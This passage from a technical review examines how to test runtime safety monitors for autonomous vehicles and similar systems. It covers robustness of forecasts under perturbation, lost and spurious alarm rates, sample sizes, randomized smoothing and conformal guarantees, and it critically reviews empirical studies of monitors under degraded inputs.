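The monitor forecasts a whole probability distribution, of which the upper quantile is one point. To compare two distributions, the tester can use the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand spread along a line, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the sand has to travel, by the shortest route, to turn one heap into the other. For forecasts of a single number, it equals the average gap between matching quantiles:

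$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\int_0^1\left|F^{-1}(p)-G^{-1}(p)\right|dp$$

where $F^{-1}(p)$ and $G^{-1}(p)$ are the clean and perturbed forecasts at quantile *p*. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, build their definition of robustness on this distance. A forecaster is robust at a given input if every perturbation smaller than a set size η moves the forecast for each time step by a Wasserstein distance of less than ε. For the lane-keeping car, an engineer might require that GPS errors below 5 centimetres move no forecast by more than 10.

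The Wasserstein distance can reveal changes that the upper quantile misses. If a perturbation raises the median forecast by 30 centimetres and also narrows the distribution, the 0.995 quantile may stay the same even though the forecast is quite different. But the distance averages the changes over all quantiles, while the alarm depends on one near the top. Suppose the clean forecast has five equally likely values, −0.8, −0.6, −0.5, −0.4 and +0.1 metres, and the perturbation changes only the last, to −0.1. The Wasserstein distance is 4 centimetres, but the highest value has fallen by 20 centimetres and is now below zero. If only the top 1% of the distribution fell by 20 centimetres, the distance would be just 2 millimetres. Testers who want to know how a perturbation affects alarms therefore also have to report the shift in the upper quantile.

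Yoon and colleagues also allow for perturbations that should change the forecast in a known way. One of their tests adds a new reading to the end of the history and compares the forecasts made before and after, over the time steps that both cover. Matching forecasts by the actual time they refer to also helps when testing delay, because the tester can then separate the network's own sensitivity from the effect of the delay.

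Yoon and colleagues replaced the new reading with a false one, between a tenth and ten times the true value. DeepAR's forecasts stayed consistent when the error was small and became steadily less consistent as it grew. The experiment used time series such as exchange rates and road traffic, so the sizes of these effects do not apply to a vehicle.

### Lost alarms, spurious alarms and lost warning time

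The tester divides the windows into those with an alarm on the clean input and those without. The lost-alarm rate is the share of windows with an alarm in which the perturbation removes it. The spurious-alarm rate is the share of windows without an alarm in which the perturbation causes one.

Suppose a test has 1,000 alarm windows and 9,000 quiet ones, and the perturbation cancels 40 alarms and causes 90 new ones. The overall flip rate is 1.3% (130 of 10,000 windows), the lost-alarm rate is 4% (40 of 1,000) and the spurious-alarm rate is 1% (90 of 9,000). Another monitor could have the same flip rate by losing 130 alarms and causing none, which would make its lost-alarm rate 13%. The flip rate also depends on the mix of windows. Adding 90,000 quiet windows with the same spurious-alarm rate would lower it to about 1.0%, although the monitor would be no better.

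Even at a spurious-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor that makes a new forecast every second would raise 36 spurious alarms in an hour of quiet driving under the same perturbation. Some of them would come in unbroken runs, and a driver would experience each run as a single alarm.

The tester should also check which of the 1,000 clean alarms were right. Suppose a violation followed in 600 of those windows, so the other 400 alarms were false. If the 40 lost alarms were all false, the perturbation did not reduce safety. If they were all true, the monitor lost 6.7% of its true alarms, which is a far more serious inconsistency.

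An alarm that disappears from one window may come back in the next, so the tester measures how much warning time is lost by comparing when the first alarm sounds in the clean and perturbed runs of the same drive. If the clean alarm sounds 3 seconds before the car crosses its limit and the perturbed one sounds 1 second before, the driver loses 2 seconds of warning, in which a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 27 metres. The monitor's horizon was set at the minimum time a person needs to take over, so losing even one second leaves the driver too little time.

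The tester should count violations without any warning separately, because an average doesn't show them. An average loss of 0.3 seconds over 100 violations could mean that 30 drivers lost one second of warning each, or that 10 drivers lost three seconds each and had no warning at all.

### Why good accuracy does not settle the matter

All the published results for the forecasting monitor are measures of accuracy on clean inputs. Sharifi and colleagues compared the alarm in each window with what happened over the next three seconds, and counted true positives (*TP*, alarms followed by a violation), false positives (*FP*, false alarms) and false negatives (*FN*, missed violations). Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted:

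$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_3=\frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

The F3 score combines precision and recall and gives more weight to recall, because a missed violation is usually worse than a false alarm. These results are for the aircraft's distance from the centreline at the 0.995 quantile, averaged over 30 trained copies of each network. MQCNN and Seq2Seq are the other two networks in the comparison.

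| Network | Missed violations | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 17 | 4,026 | 0.924 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| MQCNN | 1,038 | 2,225 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Seq2Seq | 1,670 | 1,643 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| DeepAR | 10 | 19,859 | 0.712 | 1.000 | 0.961 |

Sharifi and colleagues warn that small differences in F3 score can correspond to a hundredfold difference in missed violations. The scores of Seq2Seq and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, for example, differ by less than 0.03, but Seq2Seq missed about a hundred times as many violations. DeepAR missed the fewest violations but has the lowest F3 score of the four because it raised nearly 20,000 false alarms. An engineer who compared Seq2Seq and DeepAR by F3 score alone would choose Seq2Seq, and might not realise that it missed 1,660 more violations than DeepAR and raised 18,000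 fewer false alarms. That may be a reasonable choice, but the engineer should check the counts before making it.

The monitor was less accurate for the aircraft's heading, where violations were rarer. At the same quantile, the Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted 93% of heading violations, but only 31% of its alarms were correct.

Sharifi and colleagues also scored the forecasts directly with q-Risk, which is the quantile loss added up over the test set and divided by the total size of the true values. Networks with a low q-Risk tended to have high recall. But ranking the networks by precision or F3 could give a quite different order from ranking them by q-Risk, so a developer cannot choose a network by its forecasting error alone.

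When Sharifi and colleagues extended the forecast horizon in the taxiing tests from 3 to 12 seconds, the monitors generally became less accurate. The Temporal Fusion Transformer was best at 3 seconds and DeepAR at 12, but DeepAR's best F3 score at 12 seconds was lower than the Transformer's at 3. DeepAR forecasts one step at a time, so it became slower as the horizon grew, reaching 10 milliseconds per forecast, compared with about 2 for the other networks.

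None of these scores measures how the monitor behaves on perturbed inputs. Repeating the accuracy test on perturbed inputs would give a second recall to compare with the first, but equal recalls would not prove that the forecasts are consistent. In the car tests, the Temporal Fusion Transformer at the median quantile predicted the violation in about 93 of 149 windows and missed the other 56. Suppose that on perturbed inputs it predicted all 56 of the missed violations but only 37 of the original 93. Recall would be the same, although the monitor had lost 60% of its true alarms. This case is extreme, but ruling it out requires comparing the forecasts window by window.

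High recall on the perturbed inputs limits how many true alarms the monitor can have lost, which high recall on the clean inputs does not, because each lost alarm counts as a missed violation in the perturbed run. If that run misses only 2 violations, the monitor has lost at most 2 true alarms.

### A higher quantile as a safety margin

An engineer who wants fewer missed violations can base the alarm on a higher quantile, without retraining the network. These are the car results for the Temporal Fusion Transformer:

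| Quantile | Missed violations | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.6 | 12.9 | 0.627 | 0.880 |
| 0.95 | 12.3 | 55.1 | 0.918 | 0.714 |
| 0.975 | 7.7 | 67.1 | 0.949 | 0.679 |
| 0.995 | 2.2 | 97.1 | 0.985 | 0.605 |

As the quantile increases from 0.5 to 0.995, recall rises from 0.627 to 0.985 and precision falls from 0.880 to 0.605, so about two in five alarms are false at the highest quantile. Each extra violation caught adds about one false alarm between the 0.5 and 0.95 quantiles, 2.6 between 0.95 and 0.975, and more than 5 over the last step to 0.995. Five false alarms are worth accepting to catch a violation that could kill someone, provided that the driver still responds to the real alarm.

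These figures come from a test set in which about a third of the car episodes contained a violation, far more than in ordinary driving. With ten times as many quiet windows and the same rate of false alarms, precision at the 0.995 quantile would have been about 0.13.

The higher quantile also gives some protection against perturbations. Suppose the car is about to leave its lane, and its highest forecast is +0.03 at the median and +0.45 at the 0.995 quantile. A GPS error that lowers both by 10 centimetres would cancel an alarm based on the median, but not one based on the 0.995 quantile.

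Raising the quantile does not necessarily lower the lost-alarm rate, because it also creates new alarms close to zero. For example, in a safe window with a median forecast of −0.40 and a 0.995 forecast of +0.02, the higher quantile causes a false alarm, and the same GPS error cancels it. If there are many such windows, the overall lost-alarm rate may rise even though the true alarms have become harder to cancel. This is another reason to count true and false alarms separately.

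The protection also shrinks as the network becomes less uncertain, because the gap between the median and the 0.995 quantile narrows. A perturbation that makes the network overconfident therefore reduces the margin when it is needed. A fixed margin, such as an alarm at −0.20 instead of zero, avoids this weakness but adds the same 20 centimetres on an easy straight road as in a difficult bend.

### How many windows a test needs

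The lost-alarm rate from a test is only an estimate. For 40 lost alarms in 1,000 independent alarm windows, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.0% to 5.4%. If no alarm is lost in *n* independent windows, the upper limit *p* on the true rate at 95% confidence is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

which is close to 3/*n*. No lost alarm in 3,000 windows therefore means that the true rate is probably below 0.1%. All 3,000 have to be alarm windows, since a quiet window has no alarm to lose. With one alarm window in ten, as in the example above, the tester would need 30,000 windows in total.

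The windows also have to be independent, but those from the same drive are not. In the taxiing tests, a new window starts every second, so two neighbouring windows share 11 of their 12 seconds. The counts in the results imply that about 49,000 windows contained a violation, but they came from only about 1,040 runs, an average of 47 per run. Many of these windows must have shown the same aircraft following the same imaginary line.

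A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much information such windows hold. If there are *m* windows per run and the results of two windows from the same run have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent windows is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If windows from the same run have a correlation of 0.5, the 49,000 windows carry as much information as about 2,000 independent ones. If a perturbation cancelled no alarms in any of the 49,000, the upper limit on the rate of cancelled alarms would be about 0.15%. Treating the windows as independent would give 0.006%. At a correlation of 1, each run counts as a single observation.

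The tester can avoid the problem by taking one window from each drive, or can keep all the windows and estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. The bootstrap draws whole drives at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as in the original test. It then calculates the lost-alarm rate, and repeats this a thousand times to see how much the rate varies. The bootstrap does not work if the original test had no lost alarms, because every repetition then gives a rate of zero. In that case, the tester can use the number of drives as *n* in the formula for the upper limit.

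Adding different random noise to one window 3,000 times gives a good estimate of how fragile that window is, but it still tests only one moment in one drive.

The car tests are small by this standard. Only about 59 episodes contained a violation, so even a monitor that lost no alarms in them could have a true lost-alarm rate of 5%. The confidence intervals that Sharifi and colleagues report do not reflect this uncertainty. For example, the interval for recall at the 0.995 quantile, 0.985 ± 0.002, describes the variation between 30 copies of the network trained and tested on the same episodes. Recall on a new set of drives could fall well outside that interval.

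### Bounding how sensitive the forecast is

Testing more windows lowers the limit on the lost-alarm rate but cannot bring it to zero. For some windows, it is possible to prove that no perturbation up to a given size can change the alarm. The proof needs a sensitivity bound, a number *L* such that changing every reading by at most η changes every forecast by at most *L*η. The highest forecast then also changes by at most *L*η, so the alarm cannot change if

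$$\left|\max_{1\le i\le h} u_{t+i}\right| > L\eta$$

Suppose *L* is 2 and the GPS error is at most 20 centimetres, so no forecast can move by more than 40 centimetres. In window B the highest forecast is 2.5 metres below zero, so no such error can cause an alarm. In window A the highest forecast is only 10 centimetres above zero, so the alarm is not guaranteed to survive such an error. The tester can make this check for every window in a recording and report the share with guaranteed alarms, or have the monitor make it on the road.

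It is hard to find a value of *L* that is both correct and small enough to be useful. A tester who tries many perturbations and takes the largest change in the forecast gets only an estimate, which may be too low. Mathematical bounds are safe, but for a large network they can be so high that hardly any window passes. Yoon and colleagues note that methods that directly control a network's sensitivity have been limited to networks of moderate size.

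They use randomized smoothing instead, which works with a network of any design. For each forecast, a program makes many copies of the history, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every reading, and runs the forecaster on each copy. The smoothed forecast is the distribution of all the results together. A small change to the history makes little difference to it, because the noisy copies of the original and the changed history largely overlap. Yoon and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the smoothed forecast can move, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of perturbation. For very small perturbations, the bound is

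$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(G(r))\right)dr$$

where *G*(*r*) is the probability that the smoothed forecast gives to values up to *r*, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. If the smoothed forecast is itself a normal curve with standard deviation *s*, the expression simplifies to *s*/σ. With *s* = 30 centimetres and σ = 10 centimetres, the forecast moves by at most three times the size of the perturbation.

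In tests on DeepAR, smoothing usually reduced the forecast error under moderate and large attacks, but sometimes increased it slightly under weak ones. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) extends the technique to networks that forecast several series together.

The guarantee is weaker for a monitor than it appears, because the Wasserstein distance averages over all quantiles. A limit of 1 centimetre on that average would still allow the top 0.5% of the distribution to fall by 2 metres, and the alarm depends on that part. An engineer could smooth the alarm instead of the forecast, by computing the alarm for each noisy copy and taking the majority result. Under the standard guarantee for smoothed classifiers, if a share *p* > 1/2 of all possible noisy copies gives an alarm, no perturbation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can change the majority.

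With σ at 10 centimetres and 99% of the copies in favour, the limit is 23 centimetres. It applies to the combined size of the errors, the square root of the sum of their squares. If nine readings are each wrong by 5 centimetres, the combined size is 15 centimetres, which is within the limit, but if each is wrong by 8 centimetres, it is 24 centimetres, which exceeds the limit.

However, at 2 milliseconds per forecast, processing a thousand copies one after another for a vote would take 2 seconds of a 3-second warning, so the vehicle's computer would have to process them in parallel. The guarantee also covers only the consistency of the vote, not its accuracy.

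### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee, about how often the forecast will be too low. It corrects the forecast using the monitor's errors on drives that were not in its training data.

An engineer takes one window from each of, say, 999 such drives and subtracts the highest forecast from the highest true value of the metric. A positive result means the forecast was too low. For an allowed failure probability δ of 0.5%, the engineer sorts the results and takes the 995th smallest, which might be 12 centimetres. The monitor then adds 12 centimetres to its highest forecast before deciding whether to raise an alarm. If new drives resemble the 999, the true metric will exceed the corrected forecast with a probability of at most 0.5%. This bound covers the whole horizon, whereas the network's own 0.995 quantile applies to each second separately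 and may be badly calibrated.

The monitor can miss a violation only if the corrected forecast is too low, so the chance of a missed violation is also at most 0.5% per window. This limit is less reassuring if violations are rare. If one window in a hundred contains a violation, the monitor could miss half of the violations and still meet the guarantee.

Noise, bad weather and sensor faults create another problem, because drives that contain them may no longer resemble the 999. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, extend the guarantee to new drives that differ from the old ones by a limited amount. One of their measures of the difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sets of conditions give to any event. If this distance is at most ε, the engineer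 takes a higher quantile of the sorted errors, at the level

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{K}\right)(1-\delta+\varepsilon)$$

where *K* is the number of calibration drives.

The simplest example is a simulated F-16 aircraft that has to stay at least 60 feet above the ground. All the flights follow one flight path with random noise added to the height. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 feet for the calibration flights and 3.5 feet for the test flights. The allowed failure probability was 20%, and ε was 0.142. With 2,000 calibration flights, the formula gives roughly the 94th percentile of the errors instead of the 80th. Across 50 repetitions, the corrected method reached the required 80% success rate and the uncorrected method did not.

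The correction works only when ε is smaller than δ. Otherwise, the formula requires a quantile of 100% or more, and the only safe correction is infinite, which would keep the alarm on permanently. For a failure probability of 0.5%, the new conditions must therefore differ from the old by less than 0.5%. The number of drives needed also rises steeply near this limit, from 199 when there is no difference to 999 when ε is 0.4%.

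A total variation distance of 0.5% is very small in practice. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a robot arm picks up a box from a random place in a square 20 centimetres wide, and the test conditions shift the square by 1 centimetre along both axes. This shift alone produces a total variation distance of almost 10% between the starting positions. Only the distance between the forecast errors needs to be limited, and it can be smaller. Zhao and colleagues estimate it from 800 robot runs in each set of conditions, but that is far too few to measure a difference of a fraction of a percent. An engineer with enough data from the new conditions to measure such a difference could calibrate the monitor on that data instead.

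A later paper, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), extends the method to groups of interacting vehicles and tests it on a simulated swarm of drones. They acknowledge that the size of the difference is often not known exactly in advance, and they treat ε as a setting that engineers can raise to make the monitor more cautious. This is sensible, but the resulting guarantee depends on how good the engineer's guess is.

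For occasional sensor faults, the engineer may be able to use fault logs to bound the total variation distance instead of guessing it. If the GPS fails in 0.2% of windows and everything else stays the same, the distance is at most 0.2%, whatever the GPS does during a failure. With that bound, 333 calibration drives are enough for a finite correction at a failure probability of 0.5%. But the guarantee is an average over all windows, and GPS failures are so rare that it could still hold if the monitor missed every alarm during them. An engineer who can reproduce the fault can calibrate the monitor separately on drives that contain it. The 0.5% then applies during the fault as well, but the correction is usually larger and causes more false alarms.

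## What tests of monitors under degraded inputs have found

Very few experiments have measured lost and spurious alarms on paired inputs. Most researchers degrade the camera image, which disturbs the monitored component and often the monitor too, and then count how many of the resulting failures the monitor catches. Like the foggy laps in Udacity, these tests show how accurate a monitor is in bad conditions but reveal less about its consistency.

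### Detecting errors without preventing accidents

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three scores that judge a monitor by its effect on the vehicle. The scores use two totals, *S* for safety and *M* for progress on the journey, each added up from a given moment to the end of the drive. With *f* for the perception component alone, *f,m* for the component with its monitor and *f\** for perfect perception, the scores are averages over all the situations in the operational design domain:

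$$SG=\mathbb{E}\left[S_{f,m}-S_f\right],\qquad RH=\mathbb{E}\left[S_{f^*}-S_{f,m}\right],\qquad AC=\mathbb{E}\left[M_f-M_{f,m}\right]$$

Safety gain (*SG*) is the danger the monitor removes, residual hazard (*RH*) is the danger that remains, and availability cost (*AC*) is the progress the vehicle loses because of the monitor. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the danger that perception errors would cause without a monitor. The averages cover a test set because nobody can average over every possible situation.

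In their driving example, a car in the CARLA simulator follows a city street until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. An object detector draws boxes around pedestrians, and the car brakes if a box overlaps a danger zone in front of it. The monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if the boxes change implausibly from one frame to the next. Guerin and colleagues ran this one scenario 53 times with twelve image perturbations, including smoke, sun flare, rain and missing blocks of pixels, most of them at several strengths. They then scored the same runs in two ways:

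| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents, and time spent moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good by the first method, since it caught 76% of the detector's errors, which occurred in about 25% of frames. By the second method, it prevented only four of the about eight accidents that would have occurred in the 53 runs, and it reduced the car's driving time by 80%.

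The two results are compatible because a single alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. The first row implies false alarms on 9% of the correct frames, which is enough to end most runs early. A single alarm before the collision would also have saved the pedestrian, so the monitor must have missed the error repeatedly in the four remaining accidents. One likely reason is that neither of its checks responds when the detector misses a pedestrian in an image with normal contrast.

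A monitor that stopped the car in the first frame would have prevented all eight accidents, but its availability cost would have been almost 1, so the safety gain is of little use without the availability cost. The experiment is small and covers only one scenario. The car stops instantly, which makes the monitor look better, and Guerin and colleagues chose the monitor to demonstrate the scores, not for its quality. The experiment is good evidence that frame-by-frame accuracy can be misleading, but it doesn't show how well better monitors would do.

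They found a similar gap for a drone that has to choose an emergency landing site. Its monitor re-examines each candidate site at full resolution. On 420 images, 350 of them perturbed, the monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on the unsafe sites it rejected, but only about a third when scored on the site the drone finally chose. Rejecting a good site can also be dangerous, because the drone may have no better option than to open its parachute where it is. A car making an emergency stop on a motorway has much the same problem.

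### Comparing explanations on clean and degraded images

Some recent driving models give a written reason for each path they plan. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested whether a change in that reason could serve as an alarm. The model, Nvidia's Alpamayo R1, takes in images from several cameras and plans a path of 64 points over the next 6.4 seconds. It also writes a one-sentence reason for the path, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking.

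The test used 1,996 recorded driving scenes. The model processed each scene once with clean images and once under each of eight perturbations. A change of even one word in the explanation counts as an alarm. A scene counts as unsafe if the perturbation moves the planned path by more than 5 metres. The false-positive rate is the share of scenes not counted as unsafe in which the explanation changed. σ is the standard deviation of the random error added to the pixels.

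| Perturbation | Unsafe scenes | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 18.1% | 76.5% | 0.037 |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 18.8% | 78.7% | 0.041 |
| Bright image | 34.7% | 72.8% | 0.102 |
| Heavy fog | 47.3% | 60.0% | 0.102 |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 48.5% | 60.1% | 0.113 |
| Dark image | 51.7% | 63.5% | 0.128 |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 61.0% | 62.4% | 0.189 |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 70.6% | 63.3% | 0.271 |

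The false-positive rate rises with the share of unsafe scenes. Recall drops to about 60% in heavy fog and moderate noise, then stays near that level even under the most severe noise. The alarm still misses more unsafe changes as noise increases, because there are more of them to miss. It missed one in 4% of all scenes at σ = 10 and in 26% at σ = 70.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the alarm as reliable when it sounds, because its precision stays between 0.79 and 0.85 in all eight conditions. Under severe noise, however, a precision of 0.85 is only a modest improvement on chance, because 70.6% of scenes are unsafe and an alarm raised at random would be right 71% of the time. At σ = 10, the real alarm is right 82% of the time, compared with 19% for a random one.

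The 5-metre threshold is also lower than it sounds, because Priyadershi and Frtunikj define deviation as the square root of the sum of the squared distances at all 64 points. A path that shifts by just 63 centimetres at every point reaches the threshold (0.625 × √64 = 5). They say a 5-metre deviation is enough to put a car several lanes out of its lane at highway speed, which doesn't follow from their definition. The average distance between the planned path and the one the car really took rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres at σ = 70, so in many unsafe scenes the new plan may have been no worse than the old one. The results show that explanations and plans tend to change together, but a closed-loop test is needed to find out whether the car would have hit anything.

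The alarm also can't work on the road in this form. It compares the explanation for a degraded image with the explanation for a clean image of the same moment, and a car in fog has only the foggy image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and don't claim the monitor is deployable. They suggest comparing the explanations for consecutive frames and treating a sudden change as a warning if the scene hasn't changed, or training a small classifier to predict large deviations from the explanation alone. They have validated neither idea. The first would probably miss fog that was already there when the drive began, since every frame might then produce the same wrong explanation. The second would have to work even though the model states that the lane is clear with practically the same confidence on good and bad images. Speed is another obstacle, as the model took 8 to 15 seconds per scene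 on a data-centre processor.

### Noise in the monitor's own inputs

The closest thing to a consistency test of a learned safety monitor comes from medicine. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) tested monitors for an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and sets the insulin dose. Each monitor reads recent sensor values and insulin commands, and warns if the latest command is likely to lead to dangerously high or low blood sugar.

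All the patients were simulated. Zhou and colleagues ran 8,800 simulations in each of two simulators, which had different insulin controllers. They compared a plain neural network with a recurrent one, which has an internal memory and processed half an hour of readings in sequence. They then perturbed the recorded data, either by adding random noise to the sensor readings, with a standard deviation between 10% and 100% of the readings' own, or by applying a worst-case attack called the fast gradient sign method. This method calculates which direction of change in each input would most increase the network's error, and shifts every input slightly that way.

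On clean data, the recurrent monitor outperformed the plain network in both simulators. In one of them, its F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the plain network. Noise reduced the recurrent monitor's score by 36.8% and the plain network's by 9.1%, leaving the plain network ahead. Zhou and colleagues also found that more of the recurrent monitor's verdicts flipped. They suggest that the disturbance affects both its current reading and its memory. In one example of the attack, a barely visible change turned a verdict of "unsafe" with 93% confidence into "safe" with more than 99.9% confidence.

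In the other simulator, the plain network's F1 score rose as the noise increased, with higher recall but lower precision. Judging by the F1 score alone would therefore suggest that noise improved the monitor. Zhou and colleagues tentatively suggest that the noise produced many new alarms, some of which happened to coincide with hazards the network had missed on clean data.

They also retrained both networks with a penalty for verdicts that contradicted medical safety rules, such as the rule that insulin must stop when blood sugar is below 70. This reduced flipped verdicts by up to 22.2% under noise and 54.2% under attack, averaged across monitors and simulators. They say accuracy did not suffer, but the recurrent monitor's F1 score on clean data fell from 0.93 to 0.86 in one simulator and from 0.95 to 0.90 in the other.

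Some of these findings should carry over to cars, because the pancreas monitor, like the forecasting monitor, predicts danger from a short history of measurements and system outputs. Zhou and colleagues tested it in open-loop replay, so noise in the sensor readings did not change the actual danger. DeepAR is a recurrent network and the Temporal Fusion Transformer contains recurrent layers, so it is worth checking whether errors build up in their memory. The safety rules could also be adapted, for example by treating a car that is already close to the edge and moving outwards as in danger.

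The sizes of these effects do not apply to cars. Blood sugar changes slowly, and the simulated device takes a reading every five minutes. Noise equal to the full spread of the data is also extreme. If a car's distance from the centreline typically varied by 30 centimetres, the equivalent would be a new 30-centimetre error in every reading. Zhou and colleagues did not test errors that persist from one reading to the next, as GPS errors do.

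### Severe weather can be the easier test

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared monitors for the lane-keeping network Dave-2 in the Udacity simulator and found that they performed better in worse weather. The recordings contained 265 failures. They covered 21 laps in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, 30 laps in moderate rain, fog or snow, and further laps in sunshine driven by deliberately faulty networks.

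Two of the monitors were ensembles, with 10 and 50 networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network many times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and measures how much the steering angle varies. SelfOracle is the autoencoder monitor described earlier, and ThirdEye looks for unusual patterns in the parts of the image that influence the steering. The alarm thresholds came from sunny laps. These are the results for alarms three seconds before the car left the road, with recall first and precision second, both in per cent:

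| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty network, sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 72 | 81 / 94 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100 / 43 | 79 / 89 | 87 / 100 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (32 runs) | 96 / 23 | 63 / 21 | 88 / 60 |
| SelfOracle | 89 / 70 | 62 / 33 | 41 / 56 |
| ThirdEye | 93 / 19 | 62 / 10 | 91 / 41 |

Every monitor caught fewer failures in moderate weather than in extreme weather. A plausible reason is that a night-time snowstorm looks so different from the sunny training images that any measure of strangeness rises far above the threshold, whereas light fog can mislead the steering without looking very strange. In moderate weather, both ensembles caught every failure one second ahead, and SelfOracle caught 98%. So the alarms mostly came, but too late for a driver who needs three seconds to take over.

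The ensembles' lead is probably somewhat overstated, because Grewal and colleagues tried many configurations and thresholds and reported the ones that did best on these same laps. Their account of precision is also unclear. They say in one place that they counted false alarms on sunny laps and in another that they measured precision in abnormal conditions. If the false alarms came from sunny laps, the precision figures don't measure how often the monitors would stop a car needlessly in fog.

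A monitor's detection rate depends as much on the kind of degradation as on its strength. *TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor for image classifiers that checks eight simple statistics. It reports that the reference detector, when set to give false alarms on 1% of clean images, flagged 76.2% of images with severely altered contrast but far fewer under most other corruptions. Altering the contrast strongly changes one statistic, the spread of the pixel values, while noise, blur and compression each change several statistics a little. A test that used only altered contrast would therefore greatly overstate this monitor's ability to detect degraded images.

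A monitor can also look good by warning too readily. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, a preprint, describes a network that scores the health of a camera image between 0 and 1. Aher applied twelve degradations to street images at rising severity, and counted the object detector as having failed once its accuracy was 20% below its clean level. The detector failed under seven of the degradations, and the monitor's warning came first in all seven. But the monitor also gave a warning under the other five, where the detector never failed. For fog, the health score that the network learns to reproduce is

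$$H=(1-s)^{1.3}$$

where *s* is the severity from 0 to 1. The warning threshold is 0.8, which the score crosses at a severity of only 0.16. The warning is early largely because the threshold is so cautious. Aher concedes that too many false warnings would erode drivers' trust and that each vehicle would need its own threshold.

The health score is also harder to predict for some degradations than for others. In *DRIVE-C* (2026), a baseline network's predictions followed the severity of underexposure and motion blur fairly well, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.73. For sensor noise, compression and defocus, the correlations were between −0.16 and 0.12, so the predictions hardly distinguished mild cases from severe ones.

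A monitor trained to recognise the monitored component's mistakes has an advantage on clean images but can lose most of it when conditions change. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to reject photographs in which an object detector had missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal activity with that of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats a mismatch as a warning. They set the threshold on ordinary photographs so that the monitor rejected 5% of the safe ones, and kept that threshold for six other kinds of image.

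On ordinary photographs, the object detector had found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with about 65% in the images accepted by three anomaly detectors that used only the object detector's features. On photographs taken in rain, snow or fog, the figure was 71.4% for the monitor and 68.3% for the best of the three anomaly detectors. Across all six kinds of image, most of them artistic styles such as cartoons and sketches, the averages were 34.2% and 32.8%. The margin is large only on ordinary photographs, although the abstract reports large margins over such detectors. The images were not driving scenes, and there are few other monitors to compare with this one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that very few out-of-distribution monitors exist for object detection.

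### When the monitor and the component fail together

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of encounters and its monitor fails to flag 10% of those misses. The car then misses a pedestrian without warning in 0.2% of encounters. If most of the misses happen in fog, and the monitor also fails in fog, that figure could approach 2%. A test on clean images would not reveal this, because it would include few of the misses that fog causes.

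Ferreira and colleagues distinguish internal monitors, which are part of the monitored network, from external ones, which observe its inputs, internal activity or outputs. A monitor that relies on the same processed image as the component may well fail when the component does. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's experiment, the same model produces the explanation and the planned path. With noise of σ = 10, the path moved 12.8 times as far when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same, but at σ = 70 it moved only 2.7 times as far. Severe noise moved the path by 8.6 metres on their measure even when the explanation did not change. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that the model uses common phrases when the image is too poor to guide its wording, though they haven't tested this.

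Guerin and colleagues found similar results in an image classification experiment. They altered the brightness of 10,000 small test images and compared two monitors of a classifier, one using the classifier's own internal features and the other using features from a separate autoencoder. Based on the published scores, the first monitor flagged 23% of the classifier's wrong answers and 23% of its right ones, so it did no better than chance. The second flagged 57% of the wrong answers and 45% of the right ones, which is better but still poor.

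A monitor that relies on disagreement between networks misses mistakes that all of them make, as happened with the five detectors in the stop-sign drives. Grewal and colleagues' ensembles did much better but also had trouble with moderate weather, where the networks may have agreed on the wrong steering angle until shortly before the car left the road.

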